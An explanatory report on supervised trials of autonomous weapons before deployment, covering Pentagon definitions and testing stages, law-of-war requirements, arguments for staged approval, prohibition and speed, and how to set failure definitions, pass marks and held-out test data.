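# Supervised Trials of New Autonomous Weapons Before Deployment

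## What autonomous weapons are and how weapons are normally tested

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies and armies have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to aim at. Some newer ones reportedly use artificial intelligence to find targets on the ground. One proposal for introducing them safely is the supervised trial, a test or limited first use in which people watch the weapon and can stop it. The armed force begins in controlled settings and gives the weapon more freedom only as evidence of safe behaviour builds up, a practice called graded autonomy.

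Anyone judging a supervised trial of an autonomous weapon needs to know which decisions the weapon makes without a human, and what tests weapons normally go through before soldiers get them.

### Who selects the target

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on these weapons. It sorts weapons by what the operator does, largely regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that states have not agreed on a common definition. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

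A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, a pilot chooses an aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, counts it among thousands of missiles that home in on targets by themselves. The US Navy had already used a similar weapon, a radar-guided glide bomb, against ships in 1945, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The Pentagon classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it likely that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's procedure, which a test of the missile alone would not cover.

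A "target group" that an operator can select may be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, so a weapon set to attack any tank of that model would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a human still selected the targets.

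An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its operator can watch it and halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, has worked this way for decades. It protects ships from missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun can carry out every step by itself, from searching for a threat to checking whether the threat is destroyed. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can empty the magazine in about 20 seconds, and a supervisor has less time than that to stop it. The Navy has since adapted the gun for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command.

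Scharre and Horowitz's *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) found that at least 30 countries had defences of this kind for bases or vehicles, because the attacks come with too little warning for a person to direct each shot. The United States told the United Nations in 2024 that it meant its definition of autonomous weapons to describe systems such as Phalanx and Aegis, the combat system on many US warships.

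The Harpy is an unsupervised autonomous weapon. This Israeli drone carries a warhead and circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it. Crews can launch it without knowing where the radar is, according to its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY NG* (2025). Manufacturers choose such words to sell weapons, but Just Security's analysis also concludes that the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

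One weapon can fall into different categories depending on how a force uses it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who merely supervises. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Trial results from a period when a person approved every shot are weak evidence of how the weapon will behave without that approval. Outsiders may also struggle to establish which mode a force used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this.

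### Why autonomy changes testing

Testers of an ordinary howitzer measure its range, its accuracy and how often it breaks down. The soldiers who aim it are responsible for telling a tank from a tractor when they fire, and the army trains and examines them separately. An autonomous weapon has to distinguish targets itself, so testers also have to measure how well it does this.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the central problem is that, with no operator in continuous control, the system itself has to observe its surroundings, interpret them, decide and act across a wide range of conditions and missions. The guidebook also describes a shift in responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A rifleman who sees a child step into view holds fire, even if nobody planned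 for that situation. For an autonomous weapon to do the same, someone must have anticipated the situation, built a response to it and checked that the response works.

The number of possible test situations grows quickly as more conditions vary. Every weapon has operating limits, which are the places, times, weather, target types and enemy actions that its makers intend it for and its testers have tried it in. Suppose these limits cover five kinds of terrain, three times of day, four kinds of weather, six target types and four enemy tricks such as decoys or jamming. That makes 1,440 combinations (5 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 4), even without varying the distance, the viewing angle or the civilians nearby. No test programme fires a live weapon in all of them, so testers have to choose which to try, and that choice deserves as much scrutiny as the results.

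Testers most want to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The US paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces as examples. It also includes attacks on an authorised target when the facts have changed since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. Every component may work correctly in such a case, so the Department of Defense's definition of failure covers human error, confusing controls, jamming and decoys as well as broken parts. The department uses "minimising failure" to mean reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, because only a weapon that never fired would carry no risk.

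How hard an autonomous weapon is to test depends partly on how developers made its decision-making software. With hand-written rules, an engineer writes the conditions, for example that a radar track is a threat if it closes on the ship above a certain speed and on a certain course. A colleague can read the rule, test it just above and just below each threshold, and trace a wrong shot to the line of code that caused it. With machine learning, developers collect thousands of labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and lorries, and an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for "tank", and engineers generally cannot work one out from the numbers. The answers may depend on something incidental, such as snow on the ground in most of the tank pictures, and the program will then pass every test that shares this coincidence.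 This is why the guidebook warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Retraining can also change answers that the developers meant to leave alone, so old test results may not hold for a new version. Hand-written software can also behave badly, because large sets of rules interact in ways that their writers did not foresee.

### The normal sequence of tests

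A weapon usually goes through developmental testing and then operational testing before fielding. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix and to check that the weapon meets its requirements. In the United States, the contractor runs its own tests, and the military service or agency responsible for the weapon also carries out developmental tests. The guidebook assumes an independent government team for the latter. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing.

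In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. A sensor that performs well for the engineers who built it may do badly with a tired crew, in dust, against opponents who are trying to fool it. The services also run these tests, and a separate Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards and approves the test plans for major programmes.

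Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use or putting it into use. Testing continues after fielding because software and enemies change. The Department of Defense requires the military services to watch for changes that make new tests necessary. Many new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

The Phalanx followed this order. The Navy ran operational tests aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, and production started in 1978, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The gun exceeded its specifications for maintenance and reliability, but these hardware measures reveal little about how well a weapon chooses targets.

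The division of labour in testing is now changing. In September 2026 the Pentagon launched Project Agincourt, a plan to create a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a new office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If that arrangement holds, the task force will both run the operational tests and deploy the weapons, which is a reason to ask who checks its findings.

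All of these stages involve verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that the specification suits the real task. The Pentagon directive requires both but doesn't define them. Suppose a specification calls for a drone to recognise a certain tank from two kilometres away in daylight, 95 times out of 100. Engineers can verify that on a range in anything from an afternoon to a month, depending on how sure they want to be. To validate the specification, they have to compare it with how the enemy might use its tanks. If the enemy parks them under netting beside farm machinery and moves them at dusk, a drone could meet the specification and still be the wrong weapon to send. In practice, validation is often weaker than verification because the requirements are poor. The Department of Defense's test officials complain of requirements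 for autonomous behaviour that are too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, or impossible to test.

### What the law of war asks of a test

A test must also address three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to confirm the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm excessive.

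The United States, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), argued that the law does not require a weapon to make legal judgements itself, such as whether its target is a military objective, so long as people can use it consistently with the principle of distinction. Lawful use then depends heavily on what the commander knows. To weigh civilian harm, the commander needs figures on how often the weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, in what surroundings, and how far the damage spreads. To take precautions, the commander needs to know how late someone can still cancel the attack. Much of this information can only come from tests, and the same evidence informs the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties.

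### What counts as a supervised trial

The most important person in a supervised trial is the overseer, who watches the weapon and has the authority and the means to stop it. An overseer is different from the operator of a supervised weapon such as the Phalanx, who will still be there in wartime. A weapon like the Harpy would have an overseer only during the trial.

People use the phrase "supervised trial" for three quite different activities:

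- **A range test** takes place on closed land or water, against dummies, hulks or target drones. Engineers control the conditions and can repeat a run many times. Stopping the weapon costs them little more than a lost run.
- **An exercise with troops** puts the weapon in the hands of the units that would use it, often against other troops who play the enemy. It can show how crews handle the weapon under pressure and whether they understand it. There are many more people and vehicles about, usually no live fire at them, and far fewer repetitions.
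- **Limited first use in operations** is real combat or patrol, in which a commander restricts the weapon to certain places, hours or targets and keeps an overseer on it. The enemy is real, civilians may be present, and a mistake can kill them. Halting the weapon may also leave the unit that relied on it exposed.

The US definition of fielding excludes testing, exercises and experiments, but includes operational use even when the weapon is officially a prototype. Under this definition, a limited first use in operations counts as fielding, whatever the service calls it.

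Under current Pentagon plans, "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote in an October 2026 letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. All three can provide evidence, but not of equal strength. A hundred test-range runs without a failure are evidence that a weapon works under that range's conditions. A few weeks of combat without a known accident may mean only that the weapon met few civilians or that nobody was able to count them.

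## The case for supervised trials and the case against relying on them

### How the proposal developed

Most of the argument for supervised trials already appears in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report by three academics for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. They worried about the "first-generation problem", in which new technology contains errors that its makers correct in the next version. Web browser users put up with such errors and install a patch, but an armed robot may kill people before anyone knows there is something to patch. In October 2007 a robotic cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14, and Lin, Bekey and Abney thought it naive to expect no more such accidents.

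Lin and colleagues did not believe that testing could remove the problem. A battlefield differs from a test range in ways that nobody can list beforehand, and a robot's program may run to millions of lines. Companies test ordinary software before they release it, but users still find bugs. A kill switch offers limited protection because the operator presses it after something has gone wrong. Lin and colleagues suggested that armed forces might, paradoxically, need the first deaths to learn how dangerous a robot is.

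They recommended a long series of increasingly difficult tests, beginning in artificial settings with no people and introducing civilians only at the end. They called such testing, followed by a gradual rollout, a "moral minimum". An armed force could deploy the robot once tests indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They also discussed starting in "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled, as a training ground. But some civilians cannot or will not leave, and a zone with no civilians provides no evidence of how well the weapon recognises them.

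In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, the Carnegie Mellon philosophers London and Danks (2018) later worked out the stages in more detail for driverless cars. They argued that a regulator can set a pass mark for cruise control because the driver decides whether the road is suitable for it. A driverless car has to identify its situation itself, and nobody can write a complete pass-or-fail test because nobody can list every situation in advance. London and Danks thought new drugs presented much the same difficulty. Doctors don't know exactly when or why a new drug works, so regulators let its use widen in steps.

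Their scheme has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in simulations and on closed sites, where developers learn the car's limits by pushing it until it fails. In transitional testing, the car goes onto real roads under close watch, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. Developers have to choose these conditions deliberately. London and Danks argue that a regulator learns little from the claim that a car has driven two million miles without an accident unless the regulator knows what the driving conditions were. In confirmatory testing, the car does its normal job while trained engineers supervise it and log every intervention, to measure how reliable it is when nobody controls the conditions.

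Approval applies to the combination of hardware, software and intended conditions. A delivery lorry approved for a few fixed routes from an airport would need new approval to deliver anywhere in the city, even if its hardware and software had not changed. A regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration could keep cars off the market, demand all the test data and order changes after approval.

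Danks and three researchers at the University of Texas then extended the idea to autonomous systems in general in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022). They proposed that authorities approve a system for a particular use in a particular context, and that a system can move back a stage as well as forward. Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link. Concrete buildings block the signal, so the same drone could be acceptable in a suburb and too dangerous in a city centre.

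Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied similar thinking to weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings replied to campaigners demanding "meaningful human control" over these weapons that people in combat often have little real control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found that 130 human errors led to the accident.

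Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" at two points instead. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed services would certify that the weapon can find and attack such a target significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. Both are necessary. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, an error that no trial of the bomb would have prevented.

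The words "in similar circumstances" make Cummings's standard harder to meet than the average that Lin and colleagues would accept. Suppose testers put a weapon and a group of soldiers through 900 runs in open desert and 100 in villages. The weapon attacks the wrong target in 1 per cent of the desert runs and 8 per cent of the village runs, while the soldiers do so in 2 per cent and 3 per cent. The weapon passes on average, with 17 mistakes to the soldiers' 21, but it fails Cummings's standard because it attacks the wrong target more than twice as often as the soldiers in the villages, where the civilians live.

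Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the standard, since it hits mapped buildings and bridges more accurately than a pilot can. But people choose those targets, so the Tomahawk is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms and provides weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. For moving targets, Cummings judged in 2019 that image-recognition software was too unreliable and that engineers did not know how to test it for errors. The software has improved greatly since then, but testing has lagged behind. *REBAR* (2026), which proposes a way to score the ethical readiness of autonomous systems, still describes an "immediate need" for a comprehensive testing framework.

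Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that states have a moral duty to test these weapons rigorously and review their legality before deploying them. The just war tradition concerns when a state may go to war and how it may fight, and they draw on a newer branch of it about how a state may prepare. They argue that a state may arm itself to protect its people but must limit the risks of starting a war unjustly and of fighting one unjustly. Weapons that use AI raise both risks because they can fail in unfamiliar conditions and operators often cannot tell why. By this reasoning, a state that skips the tests does wrong even if the weapon never misfires, because it has exposed people to a risk it could have reduced.

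Regan and Davidovic also want testers to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job, and to repeat tests when the weapon moves to a new setting. They recommend gradual deployment in many cases, much as hospitals give junior doctors more freedom over time.

### The shared argument

These authors disagree about the pass mark, but they rely on roughly the same argument:

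1. The first versions of an autonomous weapon contain faults that nobody knows about.
2. Some of these faults appear only in use.
3. Supervision limits the harm that the faults do.
4. So an armed force should supervise and limit the weapon's early use.

Few engineers would dispute that a new weapon has unknown faults, but it is harder to say which version counts as the first. Developers may update a weapon's software every few weeks, and because retraining can have side effects, each update is to some extent a new first version. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) likewise argues against one-time approval of drones and robots because it misses later changes in performance and risk.

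The reason to hold a supervised trial, rather than more range tests, is the premise that some faults appear only in use. Experience with ordinary software supports this premise. Lin and colleagues conclude from it that a force should expose people to the weapon only after it has exhausted the tests that endanger nobody. An official in a hurry could instead argue that the range tests can be short, since use will expose the remaining faults anyway. But early use will not reveal every fault either. A summer trial will miss a fault that appears only in snow, and a supervised trial may miss one that takes an hour to develop if the overseer always steps in after ten minutes.

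The claim that supervision limits harm is the weakest of the three premises, and it needs checking for each weapon. An overseer may be able to cancel an engagement before the weapon fires, but this takes time and good information. Cummings puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. The F-15 pilots over Iraq could have held their fire but had misread what they saw. An overseer can also withdraw the weapon after its first mistake. This is more dependable and may prevent later mistakes, but it does not protect the victims of the first.

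Limits on place, time and target don't depend on a person reacting in time. A weapon tested over empty sea with ten minutes of fuel, too little to reach land, cannot hit a school. In many trials these limits probably protect people more than the overseer does, so a plan that describes the overseer's console at length should not cover the boundaries of the test area in one line.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the weapon being worth having. The argument concerns how to introduce an autonomous weapon, so a state could accept all of it and still decide not to build one. The conclusion also depends on somebody acting on bad results, because a trial that cannot lead to rejection or redesign exposes people to the weapon for very little benefit.

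### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

Some parts of drug regulation transfer well to weapons. Regulators let a few people take a drug before many do, they approve it for particular conditions, and they collect reports of side effects for years afterwards. Drug trials also use control groups, and Cummings's standard requires something similar, because testers can show that a weapon does better than soldiers only by putting soldiers through the same situations.

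One difference is that an enemy will study a weapon for weaknesses as soon as it has faced the weapon a few times or captured one. London and Danks designed their scheme for roads, where traffic and weather change but other drivers aren't trying to defeat the car. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they don't study the drugs. Because enemies adapt, trial results may be out of date within months, even if the software hasn't changed.

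Patients in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, and the drug may help them, whereas civilians near a weapon have not consented and may live on the side it is attacking.

Secrecy is also a problem, because London and Danks's regulator has to see all the data, and armed forces have a good reason to hide theirs. An enemy who learned when a weapon fails could use that knowledge to beat it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), no state was known to have released information about a weapons review that rejected a proposed weapon. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states publish their testing process without the technical details. Outsiders could then judge whether a trial was well planned, but not whether the weapon passed.

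A defence ministry usually decides whether a weapon it wants and pays for has passed its trials, whereas the FDA has no use of its own for the drugs it judges. The closest equivalent to the FDA is probably an independent test office that sees the secret results and reports to legislators.

Staged approval is not generally accepted even for self-driving cars, which face no enemy and involve less secrecy than weapons, so a defence ministry would have no settled civilian model to copy. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that regimes for testing and approving robotaxis differ greatly, with some governments setting strict safety requirements and others keeping rules lax in the hope of leading in the technology. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a review of road trials, describes performance evaluation as still "fragmented".

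### The case for prohibition

The campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that using an autonomous weapon against people would violate human dignity even if the weapon passed every trial and never attacked the wrong person. In their view, dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as the result. They say a machine that selects people by heat, weight or sound reduces them to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. Successful trials would not answer this objection, because trials measure results.

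They also see an accountability gap. According to the 2016 report, a crime usually requires intent, which a machine cannot have. A commander who neither ordered nor could foresee an unlawful attack would generally escape conviction, and American law shields manufacturers who follow the government's specifications. Judging whether an attack is proportionate is a separate difficulty, because the answer depends on the circumstances at the moment of the strike. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a programmer could settle this in advance.

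Trials could make matters worse by getting the weapon into arsenals and making it seem normal. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, used to point out that a force could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Armed forces later used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Defenders of an autonomous weapon could likewise cite a successful desert trial to justify it, and armed forces could then use it in populated areas. States are also reluctant to give up a weapon they have spent heavily on, especially if their rivals have one too.

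Test results cannot answer the objection from dignity, but supporters of trials can question how widely it applies. A gunner who shells a map square does not consider the worth of each person in it either, and few people would ban artillery for that reason. The objection also has little force against a weapon that fires only at incoming missiles. The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the others. The suggested regulations cover predictability and reliability, and both would require testing.

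People seem to oppose these weapons partly on principle and partly because of how they might perform. The 2016 report cites a survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries in which 56 per cent opposed developing and using them. About 34 per cent of all respondents objected because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions, and good trial results would presumably not change their minds. The survey is only a rough guide because it averaged fewer than 20 respondents per country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed nine countries and deliberately measured only opposition on principle. It says that opposition which depends on civilian harm or legality would need separate questions.

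On accountability, Lin and colleagues reply that a robot is a tool, and that military law already holds commanders responsible for the tools they choose. If a hidden defect caused the harm, the manufacturer or programmer would be responsible. Trial records strengthen this reply. If a weapon hits a bus, a commander who had read that it mistook buses for troop carriers in four of 100 runs can hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable. The accountability gap remains for faults that no trial revealed, and for manufacturers while the law protects them. Cummings wanted to end that protection.

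On legal judgement, supporters can cite the American argument that the law requires people, not the weapon, to exercise judgement. This argument is more convincing when less can change between the launch and the strike. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in a small area of open sea for ten minutes can estimate the likely civilian harm fairly well. If the weapon is to search a town for two days, an error rate from a trial is little help in predicting who will be near the target on the second day.

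The fear that a weapon will be used beyond the conditions it was tested for is harder to answer. No trial can bind a later government, and a force that is losing a war will be tempted to ignore the limits set when its weapons passed their trials. Approving a weapon only for stated uses and contexts, as Bakirtzis and colleagues propose, would at least require someone to make and sign a new decision before a weapon approved for the desert was used in a town.

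### The case for speed

Other critics think supervised trials are too cautious. After Elaine Herzberg became the first person killed by a self-driving car, the British academic Jack Stilgoe suggested that governments approve such cars the way the FDA approves drugs. Reason's *Self-driving vehicles* answered that this would most likely kill more people by delaying safer cars. The same argument applies to weapons. If an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, soldiers will keep dying in jobs it could do, and keep killing civilians by accident, for as long as the trials last. Cummings partly agrees, and holds that armed forces are obliged to use a weapon once it has proved superior to people.

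War adds a reason for haste that road traffic lacks. A country that fields an adequate weapon this year may defeat one that waits three years for an excellent one. The Pentagon has moved towards this view. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that it issued three memoranda on AI on January 9, 2026. In his AI memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

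The claim that delay leads to more deaths holds only if the weapon is better than the people it would replace, which the trials are meant to test. Suppose the weapon would save 10 lives a month if it worked as intended, but cause 30 additional deaths a month if it had a serious fault. Fielding it immediately would save lives on average only if the chance of a serious fault were below one in four. Before the trials, nobody has good grounds for saying whether that chance is 10 per cent or 40. A three-month trial would lead to 30 avoidable deaths if the weapon turned out to be sound. If the trial exposed a serious fault, it would prevent 30 deaths for every month that the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

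Militaries also usually have options between full deployment and none. In the kind of gradual deployment that Regan and Davidovic favour, soldiers get the functions that have already passed testing while testers continue with the riskier ones. For example, a base could use a new gun against drones over its own perimeter while the developers were still working on how it behaves near a road.

An untested weapon may give no advantage over an enemy. It can kill the soldiers around it, as the South African cannon did, and an opponent who discovers a weakness first can exploit it in every copy that runs the same software. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the new policy measures success by how fast units adopt the technology, not by how reliable it is. Hegseth did order monthly reports on "deployment velocity", a measure that doesn't distinguish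 good weapons from bad ones.

Advocates of speed have a stronger argument when they object to the length of trials. Fifty more runs in conditions that testers have already covered may add almost no information, and leaving a finished test report unsigned for three months makes nobody safer. London and Danks admit that their scheme would slow some development but think the delay is justified. They support this with the comparison to drugs rather than with an estimate of the lives at stake on each side.

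How much delay is reasonable depends on the weapon and the war. A country under daily bombardment, with few interceptors left, could reasonably field a new missile defence on thin evidence. The weapon might still hit a friendly aircraft, but its intended targets would be incoming missiles that are about to kill people. The case for haste is much weaker for a weapon that hunts vehicles on roads civilians also use, because a fault could kill many of the people that rushing it into use was meant to save.

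## Setting the task, the pass mark and the number of trials

The length of a supervised trial depends mostly on how rare a failure it must rule out. About 30 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a weapon that fails one time in ten, but ruling out one that fails one time in a thousand takes about 3,000. These numbers are meaningful only if the people in charge agreed before the first run on what the weapon should do, in what conditions, and what counts as failing, because once they have the results, they can usually find a definition under which the weapon passed.

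### The task and its limits

Autonomous behaviour is hard to specify in a form that testers can check. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers with no background in autonomy may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. They may then list the objects the arm must avoid, which leaves it free to hit anything they forgot. Or they may delete the detailed behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with little more than a general aim.

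Requirements for weapons can go wrong in the same way. "Do not attack civilian vehicles" leaves it unclear whether a farmer's pickup still counts as civilian once fighters have bolted a machine gun to it. A testable version might require the weapon to attack two named types of tracked armoured vehicle by day, with visibility of at least three kilometres, inside a marked area and for no more than 40 minutes, and to hold fire if the identification is doubtful. It would also have to cover surrender, such as a tank crew climbing out with their hands up.

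Such a sentence sets the weapon's operating limits. Narrow limits make testing cheaper, and they are acceptable if the force will keep to them in use. A reviewer can check this by comparing the test plan with the instructions that units will receive. If the plan covers only daylight and the instructions don't restrict use to daylight, units may use the weapon at night, when it hasn't been tested. The Department of Defense also advises asking for the minimum capability needed. This saves both money and testing, because every extra capability adds conditions to test.

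Before the first run, the team should also work out how the weapon could do harm while following its instructions. In system-theoretic process analysis, one of the methods in the guidebook, the team goes through every command that passes between people, software and machinery. For each, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early, too late or out of order, lasted too long, or stopped too soon. They then trace how each dangerous case could arise.

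The Department of Defense reports that a team used this method on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft's compulsory airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. In some cases the procedure for handing control between the person and the software was ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself have been unsafe. This is only one aircraft, and nobody knows how many problems the team missed. The method gives no probabilities, so testers can use it to decide what to look for but not to predict how often it will happen.

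### What counts as a failure

A plan for an autonomous weapon needs to count at least four kinds of failure separately:

- The weapon attacks the wrong target, such as a bus or a friendly vehicle.
- It attacks the right kind of target outside its operating limits, for example a tank beyond the boundary or after the time has run out.
- It does not stop when the overseer orders it to, or stops too late.
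- It misses a target that it should have attacked.

Destroying a tank outside the boundary should not count as a success. The commander relied on that boundary when judging the risk to civilians, and a weapon that strikes outside it may hit a bus next time.

Testers also need to count the opportunities for each kind of failure separately. If they order the weapon to stop in only 30 of 300 runs, they have 30 trials of the stop command. Runs in which the weapon meets no civilian vehicles don't test whether it would attack one. Testers need a rule for runs in which the overseer steps in before the weapon fires, because scoring these runs as successes hides errors.

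Wrong targets and missed targets have to be judged together, since developers can often reduce one by increasing the other. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, gives the example of a radar that finds vehicles by their movement. Wind can make a harmless object look like a slow vehicle. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by raising the minimum speed at which the radar reports a target, but it then misses more vehicles that are moving slowly. Somebody has to decide which mix of errors is preferable. Testers should therefore measure both kinds of error at one fixed setting, and the force should use that setting in the field. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the test for wrong targets at a less sensitive setting and the test for missed targets at a more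 sensitive one.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many of a weapon's attacks would be on civilians. Suppose a weapon classifies 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks and 980 are civilian. It correctly identifies 18 of the tanks but mistakes 10 civilian vehicles for tanks. It has classified 988 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent. Yet if it attacked every vehicle it identified as a tank, more than a third of its targets (10 of 28) would be civilian. A weapon that classified every vehicle as civilian, and so never attacked, would still be 98 per cent accurate. Officials should ask what share of the weapon's attacks were correct, which engineers call precision, and what share of the real targets it found, which they call recall.

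### The pass mark and who may change it

The best starting point for a pass mark is the amount of harm the force is prepared to accept. If it expects 2,000 engagements a year and would withdraw the weapon after more than two attacks on wrong targets in that time, the pass mark is one such attack per 1,000 engagements. If the budget pays only for enough runs to show a rate of one in 100, the trials cannot rule out 20 such attacks a year, and the official who signs the plan should know that.

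Many plans will compare the weapon with people instead. This requires figures for human error that may not exist. According to the Department of Defense, one limitation of such comparisons is that they assume standards for human operators exist and are relevant to the autonomous system. A gunner's score in a classroom test of vehicle recognition is weak evidence of how often the same gunner, tired and under fire, shoots at the wrong vehicle. The plan should state which people the weapon will be compared with, what sensors and training they will have, and how long they will have been awake.

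CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the main performance measures together, because a system with a good technical score may still perform poorly on a mission. This is sensible during development. Once the scored runs begin, though, the people who want the weapon should not be able to change the definition of failure, the operating limits or the pass mark by themselves. If a change is unavoidable, someone outside the programme should approve it in writing, and the report should give the result under both the old and new rules.

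### Test data that developers never see

Much of the testing of a weapon's recognition software uses stored data, such as images or radar recordings, because it is cheap to run thousands of examples. The danger is that developers adjust the software until it does well on those particular examples. To deal with this, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of systems that use AI, divides the data into four sets. Developers train the software on a training set. They use a validation set, from the same source, to check how well it is learning and adjust the training process. Developers and testers share a test set so that both measure the finished software in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test set, which has no examples in common with the others, and never show it to the developers.

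Shared test data become less informative each time developers use them to choose between versions. If 20 versions are all truly right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors fall at random, the best of them will score about 96.3 per cent on 1,000 images by luck alone. Developers who pick that version will report an improvement that isn't there. An independent set gives an unbiased figure the first time testers use it, but it can also become less informative with reuse, because developers learn something from every score they hear, even if they never see the images. Testers therefore need to limit the number of attempts or keep adding new examples, and the manual provides for the set to grow over time.

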